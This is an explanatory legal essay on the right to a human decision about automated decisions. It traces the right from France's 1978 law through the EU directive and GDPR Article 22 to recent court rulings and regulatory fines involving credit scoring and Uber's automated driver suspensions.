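# The right to a human decision: how governments and international bodies have worded it, and what is binding

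## What is a right to a human decision?

A right to a human decision is a rule that certain decisions about a person, such as whether to lend her money, hire her or pay her a benefit, must not be based on a machine's output alone, or that she may ask a human to review them. The oldest example is a French statute of 1978. Versions now appear in data protection laws on several continents, artificial intelligence laws, treaties and many non-binding declarations, but they differ greatly. The American legal scholar Huq (2020) complained in *A Right to a Human Decision* that no jurisdiction had precisely defined what the right entails.

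In July 2015 a man in his thirties from a thinly populated part of Finland tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company, Svea Ekonomi, turned him down. When he asked why, the company first replied that it did not have to give reasons, then that it had based the refusal on a score from an outside credit-scoring service. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the man had no record of missed payments, so the system rated him on where he lived, his sex, his age and his mother tongue. It gave fewer points to groups in which bad credit records were more common, and nobody looked at his income. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

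In March 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal forbade the practice under discrimination law and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued. A clerk adding up the same points by hand would presumably have broken the same law, so the ruling did not depend on the absence of a human. The Finnish Non-Discrimination Ombudsman said in a statement published by Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, that other creditors appeared to use similar scoring.

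Data protection lawyers call the applicant the *data subject*, the person whose data someone processes, and Svea Ekonomi the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process that data. Scoring him was *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person or predict something about them. *Automated decision-making* means reaching a decision about a person by technical means, with little or no human judgement on the outcome. A decision is *solely automated* if no human has *meaningful involvement* in it, which requires the authority, information and time to reach a different result. A decision has a *significant effect* if it changes a person's legal position or has an effect of similar weight, such as the loss of a loan, job or benefit.

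Svea Ekonomi's service fits these definitions. EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019), a notice about a separate complaint against the company, reports that Finland's data protection regulator classed the company's online credit service as automated decision-making under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. The GDPR began to apply only in 2018, but it is still useful to ask what it would have done for the man refused in 2015.

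### Four forms of the right

People are involved in every automated decision at some point. Someone at Svea Ekonomi chose the scoring service, and someone at the service chose the variables. Huq therefore argues that claims to a human decision depend on when people are involved, not on whether they are. Lawmakers have set that timing in four ways.

| Form | Who must act, and when | What the Finnish applicant would have got |
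|---|---|---|
| Prohibition on solely automated decisions | The lender, before it decides | A decision by an employee from the start, unless an exception applied |
| Right to refuse or opt out | The applicant, before the decision or on learning of it | A decision by an employee, if he knew to ask for one |
| Human review on request | The applicant, after the refusal; then the lender | A second look by an employee, who might confirm the refusal |
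| Duty of human oversight | The system's maker and the lender, for as long as the system runs | Nothing he could claim for himself |

Under a prohibition, the applicant does not need to object, or even know that a program is involved. Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union read this as "a prohibition in principle" that no individual has to invoke. Huq had read the same phrase as an opt-out, as did the international lawyer Shany in *From digital rights to international human rights*.

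The exceptions to a right matter as much as its form. The GDPR's prohibition does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Finnish regulator described Svea Ekonomi's credit decisions as essential to concluding an agreement with the customer, wording close to that of the contract exception. If that exception applied, the GDPR would have given our applicant a right to human review after the refusal, but no right to have a human make the initial decision.

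An opt-out puts the burden of objecting on the individual. According to Huq, Italy's 2003 data protection code barred exclusive reliance on automated processing in judicial proceedings, but gave people only a right to object when private bodies relied on it. People cannot object to processing they do not know about. Svea Ekonomi mentioned the scoring only after it had refused the man and initially declined to explain the refusal.

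Under human review on request, an automated decision takes effect, but the person affected can ask a human to reconsider it. Britain moved towards this form with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the Act permits solely automated decisions by default where they do not use specially protected categories of data. The controller must inform people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a bank whose website refuses a loan. The bank could let the customer telephone and have a human reconsider. Such an employee might have asked the Finnish applicant what he earned, or might have relied on the same score and refused him again.

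Human oversight differs from a right to a human decision because the duty concerns the system and need not give the affected person any claim. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and can disregard, override or reverse an output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two causal roles for the human, who is a gate if no decision can be issued without their contribution and a switch if the system produces decisions by default but they can step in. For example, an employee is a gate if a loan program waits for her approval, and a switch if it proceeds unless she vetoes the decision within thirty seconds.

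Some corrective involvement comes too late to help the individual. A supervisor who reads the logs every week might notice that the model marks down Finnish-speaking men in the countryside and fix it for later applicants, without changing the decision for the man already refused. Meeting one kind of rule may also not satisfy the other. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that a company may meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

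### Three conditions, and what falls outside them

Most of the texts apply only when there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has a significant effect. The refusal of credit in Finland seems to meet all three conditions, but many other cases do not.

The *decision* condition is hard to apply when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. In the EU court's case, a woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers took the decisions. Had the court agreed, the rule would not have covered the agency, and the lender, not knowing how the score worked, could not have explained it. The CJEU held instead that calculating the score is itself a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. On the facts before the court, banks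 refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The ruling leaves unclear how heavily a lender must rely on a score, but one that a bank weighs lightly among many other facts is probably still only preparation for a decision.

The word *solely* excludes more cases. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that Article 22 does not apply when a bank employee denies a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee is rubber-stamping it. The applicant may be unable to tell this refusal from one the article covers. The condition also gives organisations a reason to add a person for appearance's sake, a criticism that *Unequal Uncertainty* records against the British Act. Regulators and courts have had to work out for themselves how much a person must do for the involvement to count.

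The *significant effect* condition excludes trivial decisions, such as a spam filter's. A court judgment or a ruling on a pension has legal effects, and an automatic refusal of credit is the standard example of a similarly significant effect. Smaller effects are harder to classify. European data protection authorities have said that targeted advertising typically falls outside the rule, and that personalised online pricing could fall inside it if the price is high enough to shut somebody out of a good or service. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that many small decisions can add up, for instance when certain groups consistently pay a little more. The condition can miss this because it applies to each decision separately, and no single price need have a significant effect.

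Where the right is part of a data protection law, it also requires that somebody be processing personal data. A lender's model showing that 80 per cent of people in a postcode pay their bills late is not personal data, because it concerns no identifiable individual. The law begins to apply when the lender uses the model on one of those people.

### What makes a text binding

A text is binding if it creates a legal duty, and its title is a poor guide to whether it does. A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature, and once in force it binds the people and bodies within its scope. An *EU regulation* has a similar effect in every member state at once. The GDPR, for example, applies directly to companies and public authorities, with no national law needed to carry it out. The 1995 *directive* that it replaced required each member state to write its own conforming law, and Huq notes that they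 did so in various ways. A *bill* is a proposal before a legislature and binds nobody. It may lapse, or become law in altered form, as the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act did in 2024.

A government that *signs* a treaty endorses the text and signals that it intends to join. It accepts the obligations when it *ratifies* the treaty, often after a vote in parliament, but they do not bind it until the treaty is *in force*, which commonly requires a set number of ratifications. Shany reported in December 2023 that Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, had 31 of the 38 ratifications it needed, so its rule on automated decisions did not yet bind even the states that had ratified it. The African Union's Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection had entered into force that June with 15 states as parties. Its rule on automated decisions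 did not bind the 12 other states that had signed but not ratified it. A treaty in force binds states, and usually applies to a private lender only through national law.

*Recommendations*, declarations and charters are *soft law*, which states endorse without a legal duty to follow it, so a borrower refused a loan cannot sue on it. Italy's Declaration of Internet Rights (2015) and Spain's Charter of Digital Rights (2021) both touch on the right to a human decision. In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, Shany (2025) describes their purpose as helping courts and officials adapt existing constitutional rights to new technology. *Executive guidance* comes from a president's or minister's office rather than a legislature, and a successor can usually drop it. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) included opting out of automated decisions in favour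 of a human alternative, but Shany described it in 2025 as "now-abandoned".

### Explanation and appeal

A right to a human decision is different from a *right to an explanation*. People often confuse the two, but regulators' cases show the difference. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a notice from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, a finance company used algorithms to refuse credit cards to several customers with good credit, without human intervention. The commissioner fined the company €492,000 for not telling the customers enough when they asked for reasons. Berlin's regulator fined a bank €300,000 on much the same ground, as IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* reports. In the 2019 Finnish complaint, the regulator ordered Svea Ekonomi to change how it assessed creditworthiness and to disclose the logic of its system, but the published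 order does not require an employee to retake the decision.

A right to a human decision is separate from a right to an explanation, since an organisation can fully explain a machine's decision without anyone reconsidering it, and an employee can decide a case alone without giving reasons. The right to an explanation may also cover more decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets beside the GDPR's rules, gives people a right to an explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in decisions based on their output. The article does not limit this right to decisions based "solely" on that output, so it can cover decisions that a person made with a machine's help.

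A *right to appeal* is a right to challenge a decision before somebody who can overturn it. It overlaps with human review on request, and Shany lists a "right of appeal" as one form of the right to a human decision. But the GDPR lists obtaining human intervention, expressing one's point of view and contesting the decision as separate entitlements. In a human review, an employee may look at the file again without having to answer the applicant's arguments. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for a separate individual right to contest decisions, modelled on due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure.

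The Finnish applicant complained to the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman rather than using any of these. The Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and then took the case to the tribunal, which ruled two years and eight months after the refusal. Its order concerned the company's methods and did not give him a new decision on his loan.

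## Where did the idea come from?

The French rule of 1978 grew out of a scandal over government files. In early 1974 the public learned of SAFARI, a plan to use a single identification number for each person across all state records. Vitalis, in *Informatique et liberté*, recalls a March headline in *Le Monde* that linked the name to a hunt for the French. The prime minister forbade officials to link any more files without his permission, and the government appointed a commission led by two of the country's most senior judges to propose safeguards.

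The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) acknowledged finding few cases in which computers had already harmed anyone's freedom. For example, private agencies were telling employers which workers to distrust, but they did not yet keep their files on computers. The commission was more worried about the future. The number of computers in public administration had more than doubled between 1970 and 1974, and ministries were planning much larger systems.

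### From the commission to the law of 1978

Several of the commission's fears concerned decisions. The commission was disturbed by computers' reputation for never making mistakes. A program could reach a false or biased conclusion without detecting anything odd, and its users would still want to invoke the result's authority. The people affected might have no way to challenge it. In one of the commission's examples, the head of a business loses a loan because of a program he knows nothing about, working on data he could not check.

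The commission accepted computers as an aid to decisions, so long as a person then exercised real judgement. It said that leaving a machine to assess human situations entirely by itself would be a *démission*, an abdication. It also advised people who used computer models, for instance to plan transport or new towns, never to rely on the results alone.

The government's bill of 9 August 1976 applied a similar principle to decisions about individuals. Its Article 2, reprinted in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions* (Djeffal, 2020), barred courts and administrative bodies from using automated processing as the "sole basis" for any decision that involved assessing human behaviour. The rule did not cover banks or employers. Its reference to behaviour also seems to exclude routine calculations such as payroll, which the commission had considered harmless because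 they apply precise rules to objective facts.

Parliament rewrote the article. On 17 November 1977, senators adopted a version with one rule for courts and another for everybody else (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés*, 1977). The law of 6 January 1978 kept both rules word for word.

| Who decides | Bill of August 1976 | Law of January 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Automated processing could not be the sole basis | An automated profile could not be a basis at all |
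| Public administration | Automated processing could not be the sole basis | An automated profile could not be the sole basis |
| Private bodies | No rule | An automated profile could not be the sole basis |

The law is stricter on courts because the paragraph about them lacks the word *seul* ("sole"). A welfare office or a bank could use a computer's profile of somebody as long as it also relied on something else, but a judge assessing a defendant's behaviour could not use one even as one factor among many. Djeffal therefore reads the law as banning decision-support systems of this kind from the courts.

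The law was narrower than the bill in one respect, because it applied only if the processing gave "a definition of the profile or personality" of the person concerned. If a program stopped a benefit because the claimant had failed to report a change of address, the bill might have covered the decision, since the decision involved judging something the claimant did. The law probably would not have covered it, because the program would not have produced a profile of the claimant. The French law had no exceptions, and in that sense Djeffal is right to call it a "flat-out prohibition", but it did not cover every automated decision.

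A 1977 report to the Senate gave reasons for the rule. According to Djeffal, it cited "crime coefficients" in the United States and warned that decisions could lose their humane character. It also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", especially where somebody had to interpret the law. The report acknowledged that human decisions were fallible too, so its case for keeping people in charge rested less on their accuracy than on having somebody answer for the result.

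Article 2 no longer contains the 1978 wording. A law of 6 August 2004 rewrote the statute's opening provisions, and Article 2 now defines the statute's scope (JORF 1978, consolidated text).

### How the European drafts changed it

For more than a decade, few countries copied France. The German state of Hesse and the West German federal legislature had both passed data protection laws before France did, but neither law included a rule on automated decisions. The Council of Europe's Convention 108 of 1981, the first international treaty on data protection, didn't include one either. The idea spread only when the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, put it into a draft directive in 1990.

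The Commission borrowed heavily from the second French paragraph but dropped the special rule for courts. Its draft covered an "administrative or private decision" that assessed a person's conduct and was based solely on automatic processing "defining his profile or personality". French law had forbidden a kind of decision, whereas the draft required member states to give each person a right "not to be subject to" it. Both the adopted directive and Article 22 of the GDPR contain this phrase. Some lawyers read it as an opt-out before the Court of Justice ruled otherwise for the GDPR in 2023.

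Three more rounds of drafting followed, and none of the drafts was binding. The final directive, 95/46/EC, bound member states from its adoption on 24 October 1995 until the GDPR replaced it in 2018.

| Text | Decisions covered | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 1990 | Administrative or private decisions assessing conduct, with an automated profile as sole basis | None |
| Parliament's amendment, 1992 | The same, but assessing character | The person's request or consent, and some circumstances defined elsewhere in the draft |
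| Commission's amended proposal, 1992 | Administrative or private decisions that adversely affect the person, based solely on a personality profile | Contracts; laws with safeguards |
| Council's common position and final directive, 1995 | Any decision with legal or significant effects, based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects | Contracts; laws with safeguards |

The European Parliament wanted to let people agree to automated decisions. In return, its amendment would have given them a right to learn of, and challenge, the "information and arguments" behind a result that went against them. The French commission had asked for much the same in 1975. The European Commission left both the consent exception and the right to challenge out of its redrafted article, and instead introduced exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law.

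In the Commission's 1992 version of the contract exception, the safeguards for a person whose application failed "must include" arrangements for him to defend his point of view. In 1995 the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, changed "must include" to "such as". The arrangements were no longer required and became an example of a safeguard that a company might offer. Djeffal reports that governments had disagreed about whether to have a rule on automated decisions at all.

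The Council did broaden the rule in other ways. It removed the words "administrative or private", so the rule no longer depended on who made the decision. It also changed the kind of effect a decision had to have, from adverse to legal or significant.

### What Article 15 required

The final text became Article 15 of the directive. Its first paragraph required member states to give every person a right "not to be subject to a decision" if all of the following were true:

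- The decision "produces legal effects concerning him or significantly affects him".
- It is "based solely on automated processing of data".
- The processing is "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to him", such as his performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct.

The second paragraph required member states to permit such decisions in two situations, subject to the rest of the directive. One was a decision taken "in the course of the entering into or performance of a contract". If the person had asked for the contract and got it, no further safeguard was needed under this paragraph. Otherwise, there had to be "suitable measures to safeguard his legitimate interests", such as "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". The other was a decision authorised by "a law which also lays down measures to safeguard" those interests, though the article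 gave no examples of such measures.

Article 15 was the EU rule in July 2015, when Svea Ekonomi refused the Finnish applicant credit. The company's scoring evaluated his creditworthiness, which is one of the article's examples, and being refused credit is a significant effect. But the exception for contracts probably applied, because he was trying to enter into one. Because the company refused his request, it would have needed a suitable safeguard, perhaps a chance for him to explain his circumstances. Article 15 did not mention human intervention, so it did not expressly entitle him to have an employee reconsider the refusal. The Commission first proposed naming human intervention as a safeguard in 2012, when it drafted the GDPR.

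The French law of 1978 would have been stricter with the lender if it had applied. It had no contract exception, and a score meant to predict whether somebody will pay his debts is arguably an assessment of his behaviour. If so, the lender would have needed some other basis for its refusal.

More fundamentally, the rule did not fully match the Commission's reasons for it. In 1990 the Commission worried that large institutions would judge people by their "data shadow" and leave them no influence over the outcome. A rule against solely automated decisions fits that concern fairly well. In 1992, however, the Commission wrote that computer output has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character" and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities".

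This was the French commission's *démission* again, except that a person was still nominally in charge. A bank employee who signs a refusal because she assumes the computer must be right has done what the Commission feared, yet the bank can say its decision was not based "solely" on automated processing. Of the versions from 1976 to 1995, only the French rule for courts dealt with this problem directly, by keeping the profile from the judge.

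### Why it had so little effect

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, describe Article 15 as "rarely enforced, poorly understood and easily circumvented". They add that some lawyers regarded it as a second-class data protection right that lay largely dormant.

Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive applied only to decisions that were solely automated, had a significant effect on a person, and relied on processing meant to evaluate something about that person. The last condition excluded some severe decisions. For example, a program that cancelled a pension because a form arrived late would arguably not be evaluating any personal aspect of the pensioner. The GDPR later dropped this condition.

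The contract exception was also very wide. It covered the first two examples the article gave of what it was meant to control, performance at work and creditworthiness, because employers evaluate performance under employment contracts and lenders evaluate creditworthiness before making loan contracts. Where it applied, the exception replaced the right to avoid an automated decision with a right to unspecified safeguards.

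People's protection also depended on where they lived, because a directive works through national laws. Italy's 2003 code barred courts from relying exclusively on automated processing and let people object to automated decisions by private bodies. Like French law, it set different rules for courts and others, but both rules were weaker than the French ones.

The Finnish applicant's success under discrimination law suggests that people who did have a grievance could find other laws easier to use. The Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA's credit scores 28 years after the directive, and its ruling concerned the GDPR.

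Lazcoz and de Hert blame part of the failure on treating human intervention purely as an individual right. They find two purposes for it in the Commission's preparatory papers: letting people contest decisions, and keeping organisations responsible for their decisions. They consider the second more important, and want organisations to assess in advance whether their human reviewers can do anything useful, and to keep evidence of it. This would help a person who does not know that a decision about her was automated, since the organisation would have to act without waiting for her complaint, but it would not by itself get her a new decision.

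Other scholars have judged Article 15 more favourably. Lazcoz and de Hert report that Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, saw it as an early recognition of a problem that American privacy law was neglecting. Solove compared the problem to Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Joseph K. faces an authority that will not reason with him. Djeffal emphasises how far the rule spread. In 1990 it was found mainly in France, but the directive led every EU member state to adopt some version of it. The African Union's drafters later adopted the 1995 wording for their own convention.

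## What does EU data protection law guarantee?

The EU's current rule on automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has bound companies and public authorities since May 2018. It keeps the opening phrase of the 1995 directive but changes much of what follows. Regulators can fine a company up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rule.

### Article 22, paragraph by paragraph

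Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right "not to be subject to" solely automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". It mentions profiling only as one kind of automated processing, so it seems to cover decisions made without profiling, such as when a program stops a pension because a form arrived late. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) reports that lawyers still dispute this. The doubt may come from recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble, which describes a decision "evaluating personal aspects" of a person. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.

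Paragraph 2 lists three exceptions, the first of which covers a decision that is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person. Under the 1995 directive, the decision only had to be taken in the course of making or performing a contract, so the word "necessary" narrows the exception, though it is hard to say by how much. A lender that receives thousands of small online applications a day can argue that its staff could not read them all, but an employer choosing between six candidates would struggle to argue the same.

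The second exception applies where EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down "suitable measures" to protect the person. Recital 71 gives fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as examples. The third is explicit consent, which the 1995 directive did not include. Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, so a lender that offers no other way to apply for a loan can't safely rely on it.

Under paragraph 3, a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must provide "at least the right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller", and must let the person express a point of view and contest the decision. All three safeguards are now compulsory, whereas in 1995 the chance to put one's point of view was only an example of a safeguard. The paragraph does not define human intervention, require the reviewer to be independent of whoever set up the system, or suspend the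 decision during the review.

Paragraph 3 also omits decisions authorised by law, which seems to allow each such law to set its own safeguards. The CJEU largely removed that freedom in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, holding that these laws must provide at least the same three rights. A tax office that rejects returns by computer under a national statute must therefore, like a bank, provide human intervention on request.

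Paragraph 4 restricts the use of sensitive data, which the GDPR calls *special categories*. These are data that reveal a person's race or ethnicity, politics, religious or philosophical beliefs, or union membership, along with genetic data, biometric data used to identify a person, and data on health, sex life or sexual orientation. Even when an exception allows an automated decision, the controller may not base it on these data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. In either case, suitable safeguards must be in place.

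This paragraph would have given the Finnish applicant little protection, because his sex, age and address are not on the list. His mother tongue might be covered if it reveals ethnic origin, but that is arguable. Recital 71, in the preamble, states that such decisions "should not concern a child", but Article 22 contains no such ban.

### The rule for police data

The GDPR does not apply to the police when they process data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. A separate binding law, Directive 2016/680, covers that processing, and its Article 11 deals with automated decisions.

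| | GDPR, Article 22 | Directive 2016/680, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Companies and public authorities, directly | Police and other criminal justice authorities, through national law |
| Form of the rule | A right "not to be subject to" the decision | An instruction to member states to prohibit the decision |
| Effects covered | Legal or similarly significant effects | Adverse legal effects, or significant effects |
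| Exceptions | Contract, law, explicit consent | Law |
| Minimum safeguards | Human intervention, stating one's view, contesting the decision | Human intervention |
| Sensitive data | Only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest, and with safeguards | Only with safeguards; no profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data |

The police cannot rely on consent, which makes sense because a suspect is rarely free to refuse. Police could use software to put people on a watch list without an officer looking at each name, but probably only if parliament passed a statute that allowed this and gave those people access to a human.

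### Is it a prohibition or a right to object?

Article 11 is clearly a prohibition, but lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 was one too. If it is, Svea Ekonomi must qualify for an exception before it switches its system on, and a regulator can fine it for failing to, even if no customer was harmed or complained. If Article 22 is instead a right that people must invoke, the company can score everybody and only needs employees ready to decide the cases of those who object.

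Many people would never object because they do not know they can. In a survey by the Dutch data protection authority, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026).

Before the Court of Justice ruled, Thouvenin and colleagues argued that the article gives a right to object. They cited its use of the word "right" and its place in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". I think most readers would find an argument about information better.

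Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR oblige controllers to tell people about automated decisions "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If Article 22(1) is a ban, the GDPR requires controllers to announce decisions that it forbids them to make. The duty could be read as covering only decisions that an exception permits, but Thouvenin and colleagues argue that the drafters would then have cited paragraph 2, which contains the exceptions.

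The consent exception is the best argument for reading the rule as a prohibition. If people had to object, anyone happy with an automated decision could say nothing, and the exception would have no purpose. Thouvenin and colleagues concede that this is a powerful point against their view.

Supporters of reading the right as a prohibition also argue that it should be consistent with the police directive. Thouvenin and colleagues respond that the drafters used different words in the two laws and may have meant different things. But they also note that the directive's preamble describes its ban as a "right not to be subject to" a decision. This weakens their response, because EU drafters were evidently willing to use that phrase for a prohibition.

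Their other arguments are about policy. They argue that machines now often decide better than people, who tire and have their own biases, and that the Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act allowed most uses of AI. These may be good reasons to change Article 22, but a 2021 draft is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2016.

Regulators and courts mostly read the provision as a prohibition. The EU's data protection authorities jointly endorsed that reading in guidelines they revised in February 2018. Thouvenin and colleagues found three national courts that agreed, none of which explained why. An Austrian court was considering software that assessed jobseekers, a court in The Hague was considering a system for detecting welfare fraud, and an Amsterdam court was considering the ride-hailing company Ola.

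The Court of Justice settled the matter in SCHUFA by reading Article 22 as a prohibition. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the case as the court's first opportunity to interpret the article. The judges dealt with the question in only a few lines and did not discuss the argument about information duties. Their reading stands unless legislators change the article, as the Commission proposed in November 2025.

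### When a credit score is the decision

After the lender turned her down, OQ, the woman in the SCHUFA case, asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she said were wrong. The agency gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. She complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in October 2018, lost in June 2020, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. She had not asked any court for a loan or a human decision, but the Wiesbaden court referred the question of Article 22 to the Court of Justice.

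The Court went through the three conditions in turn:

- **Decision.** The GDPR does not define the word, but recital 71 states that a decision "may include a measure". The Court held that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.
- **Solely automated.** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling. The Court looked at how the agency had made the score and did not ask what happened inside the bank.
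- **Significant effect.** Because banks nearly always followed a poor score, the score itself affected the applicant significantly.

The Court's main reason was that, under any other reading, the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from either the agency or the bank.

Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency, as well as the lender, must now comply with Article 22. The agency cannot avoid this duty by arguing that a bank employee signs off on the decision. If she follows the score nearly every time, her signature does not change the fact that the agency produced it automatically.

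Awkwardly, though, whether the agency's calculation counts as a decision under this ruling depends on how its customers use it. An agency could sell the same score to two banks and be subject to Article 22 for only one of them, perhaps without knowing which.

Calculating such a score is now unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one German provision could authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and had serious doubts about that provision because it regulated how scores are used, not how they are created. The Court of Justice left the German judges to decide whether the provision could authorise the scoring. It added that national law cannot authorise profiling that breaches the GDPR's general principles, or fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against an individual's.

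### What the company must explain

In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. The information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

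An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went back to court. The court appointed an expert, who wanted the agency to disclose the personal data it had used, its formula, and the value it had assigned to CK for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the answer.

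In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR, which lets people see the data held on them, also gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of an automated decision. The main purpose of this right is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), because they cannot contest a decision effectively without knowing the reasons for it. The Court therefore put less weight on the formula behind the decision than on whether the person affected could understand the explanation.

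The company must explain concisely and intelligibly which of the person's data it used and what procedure and principles it actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, since most people could not follow either. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. The Court held that a company making this claim must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access if it would put a trade secret at risk was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

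National authorities have since applied these rules to other companies. According to PPC Land, the Austrian regulator found certain automated credit scores unlawful in September 2025, and a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores that November. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

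### The Finnish loan under both judgments

If Svea Ekonomi refused the same applicant today using the same outside score, the refusal would be an automated decision by the company. If the company drew strongly on the score, the scoring service would also have made an automated decision, and each would need an exception.

Svea Ekonomi would presumably rely on the contract exception, and would have to show that automation was necessary. The scoring service has no contract with the applicant, but it might be able to rely on the lender's, because Article 22 refers to a contract with "a data controller". The Court did not decide this in SCHUFA. If the service cannot rely on the lender's contract, it would need the applicant's explicit consent or a Finnish or EU law authorising the score.

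If the exceptions applied, he could ask for a human at both companies. An employee at the scoring service could correct the score, but only an employee at Svea Ekonomi could approve the loan.

The explanation might help him more. If the companies had to tell him how different data would have changed the result, he would learn that he would have qualified if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker, which was the core of his discrimination case. He could raise this with the reviewer within weeks of the refusal, and take it to a tribunal if she ignored it.

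### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, imposed the largest penalty yet under Article 22, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. It announced the decision four days later. Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, ranks the fine as the second-largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 over data transfers.

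The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

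The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. If it detected possible fraud, it suspended the driver's account. According to Sterling, this could happen when a driver took an unnecessary detour that raised the fare, for example, or accepted a trip without intending to complete it. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

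The regulator's reasoning follows the conditions in paragraph 1. Nobody at Uber assessed the cases, so the decisions were solely automated. They had a significant effect because drivers with blocked accounts could not earn through the app. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said in a statement quoted by PPC Land that "these decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the authority accepts that the violations have stopped.

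Uber called the fine disproportionate, and PPC Land reports that it has appealed. The company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It added that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. According to Paganini, Uber also complained that the regulator had examined old policies rather than current practices.

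The dispute over permanent deactivations is mainly factual. If an employee with real authority reviewed each case before Uber closed the account, the decision was not solely automated and that part of the finding should be overturned. But Uber's public position is not entirely clear. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports the company as saying that it *no longer* closes accounts permanently by automated means alone, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it never did.

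Uber's defence of the temporary suspensions looks weaker, since it seems to dispute their importance more than whether software imposed them. The figure of 126 drivers does not include people suspended for suspected fraud, and the regulator has not published a total. Uber also points out that drivers can dispute a suspension, but a later review does not make the original decision less automated. Under Article 22, such a review is a safeguard for automated decisions that an exception already permits.

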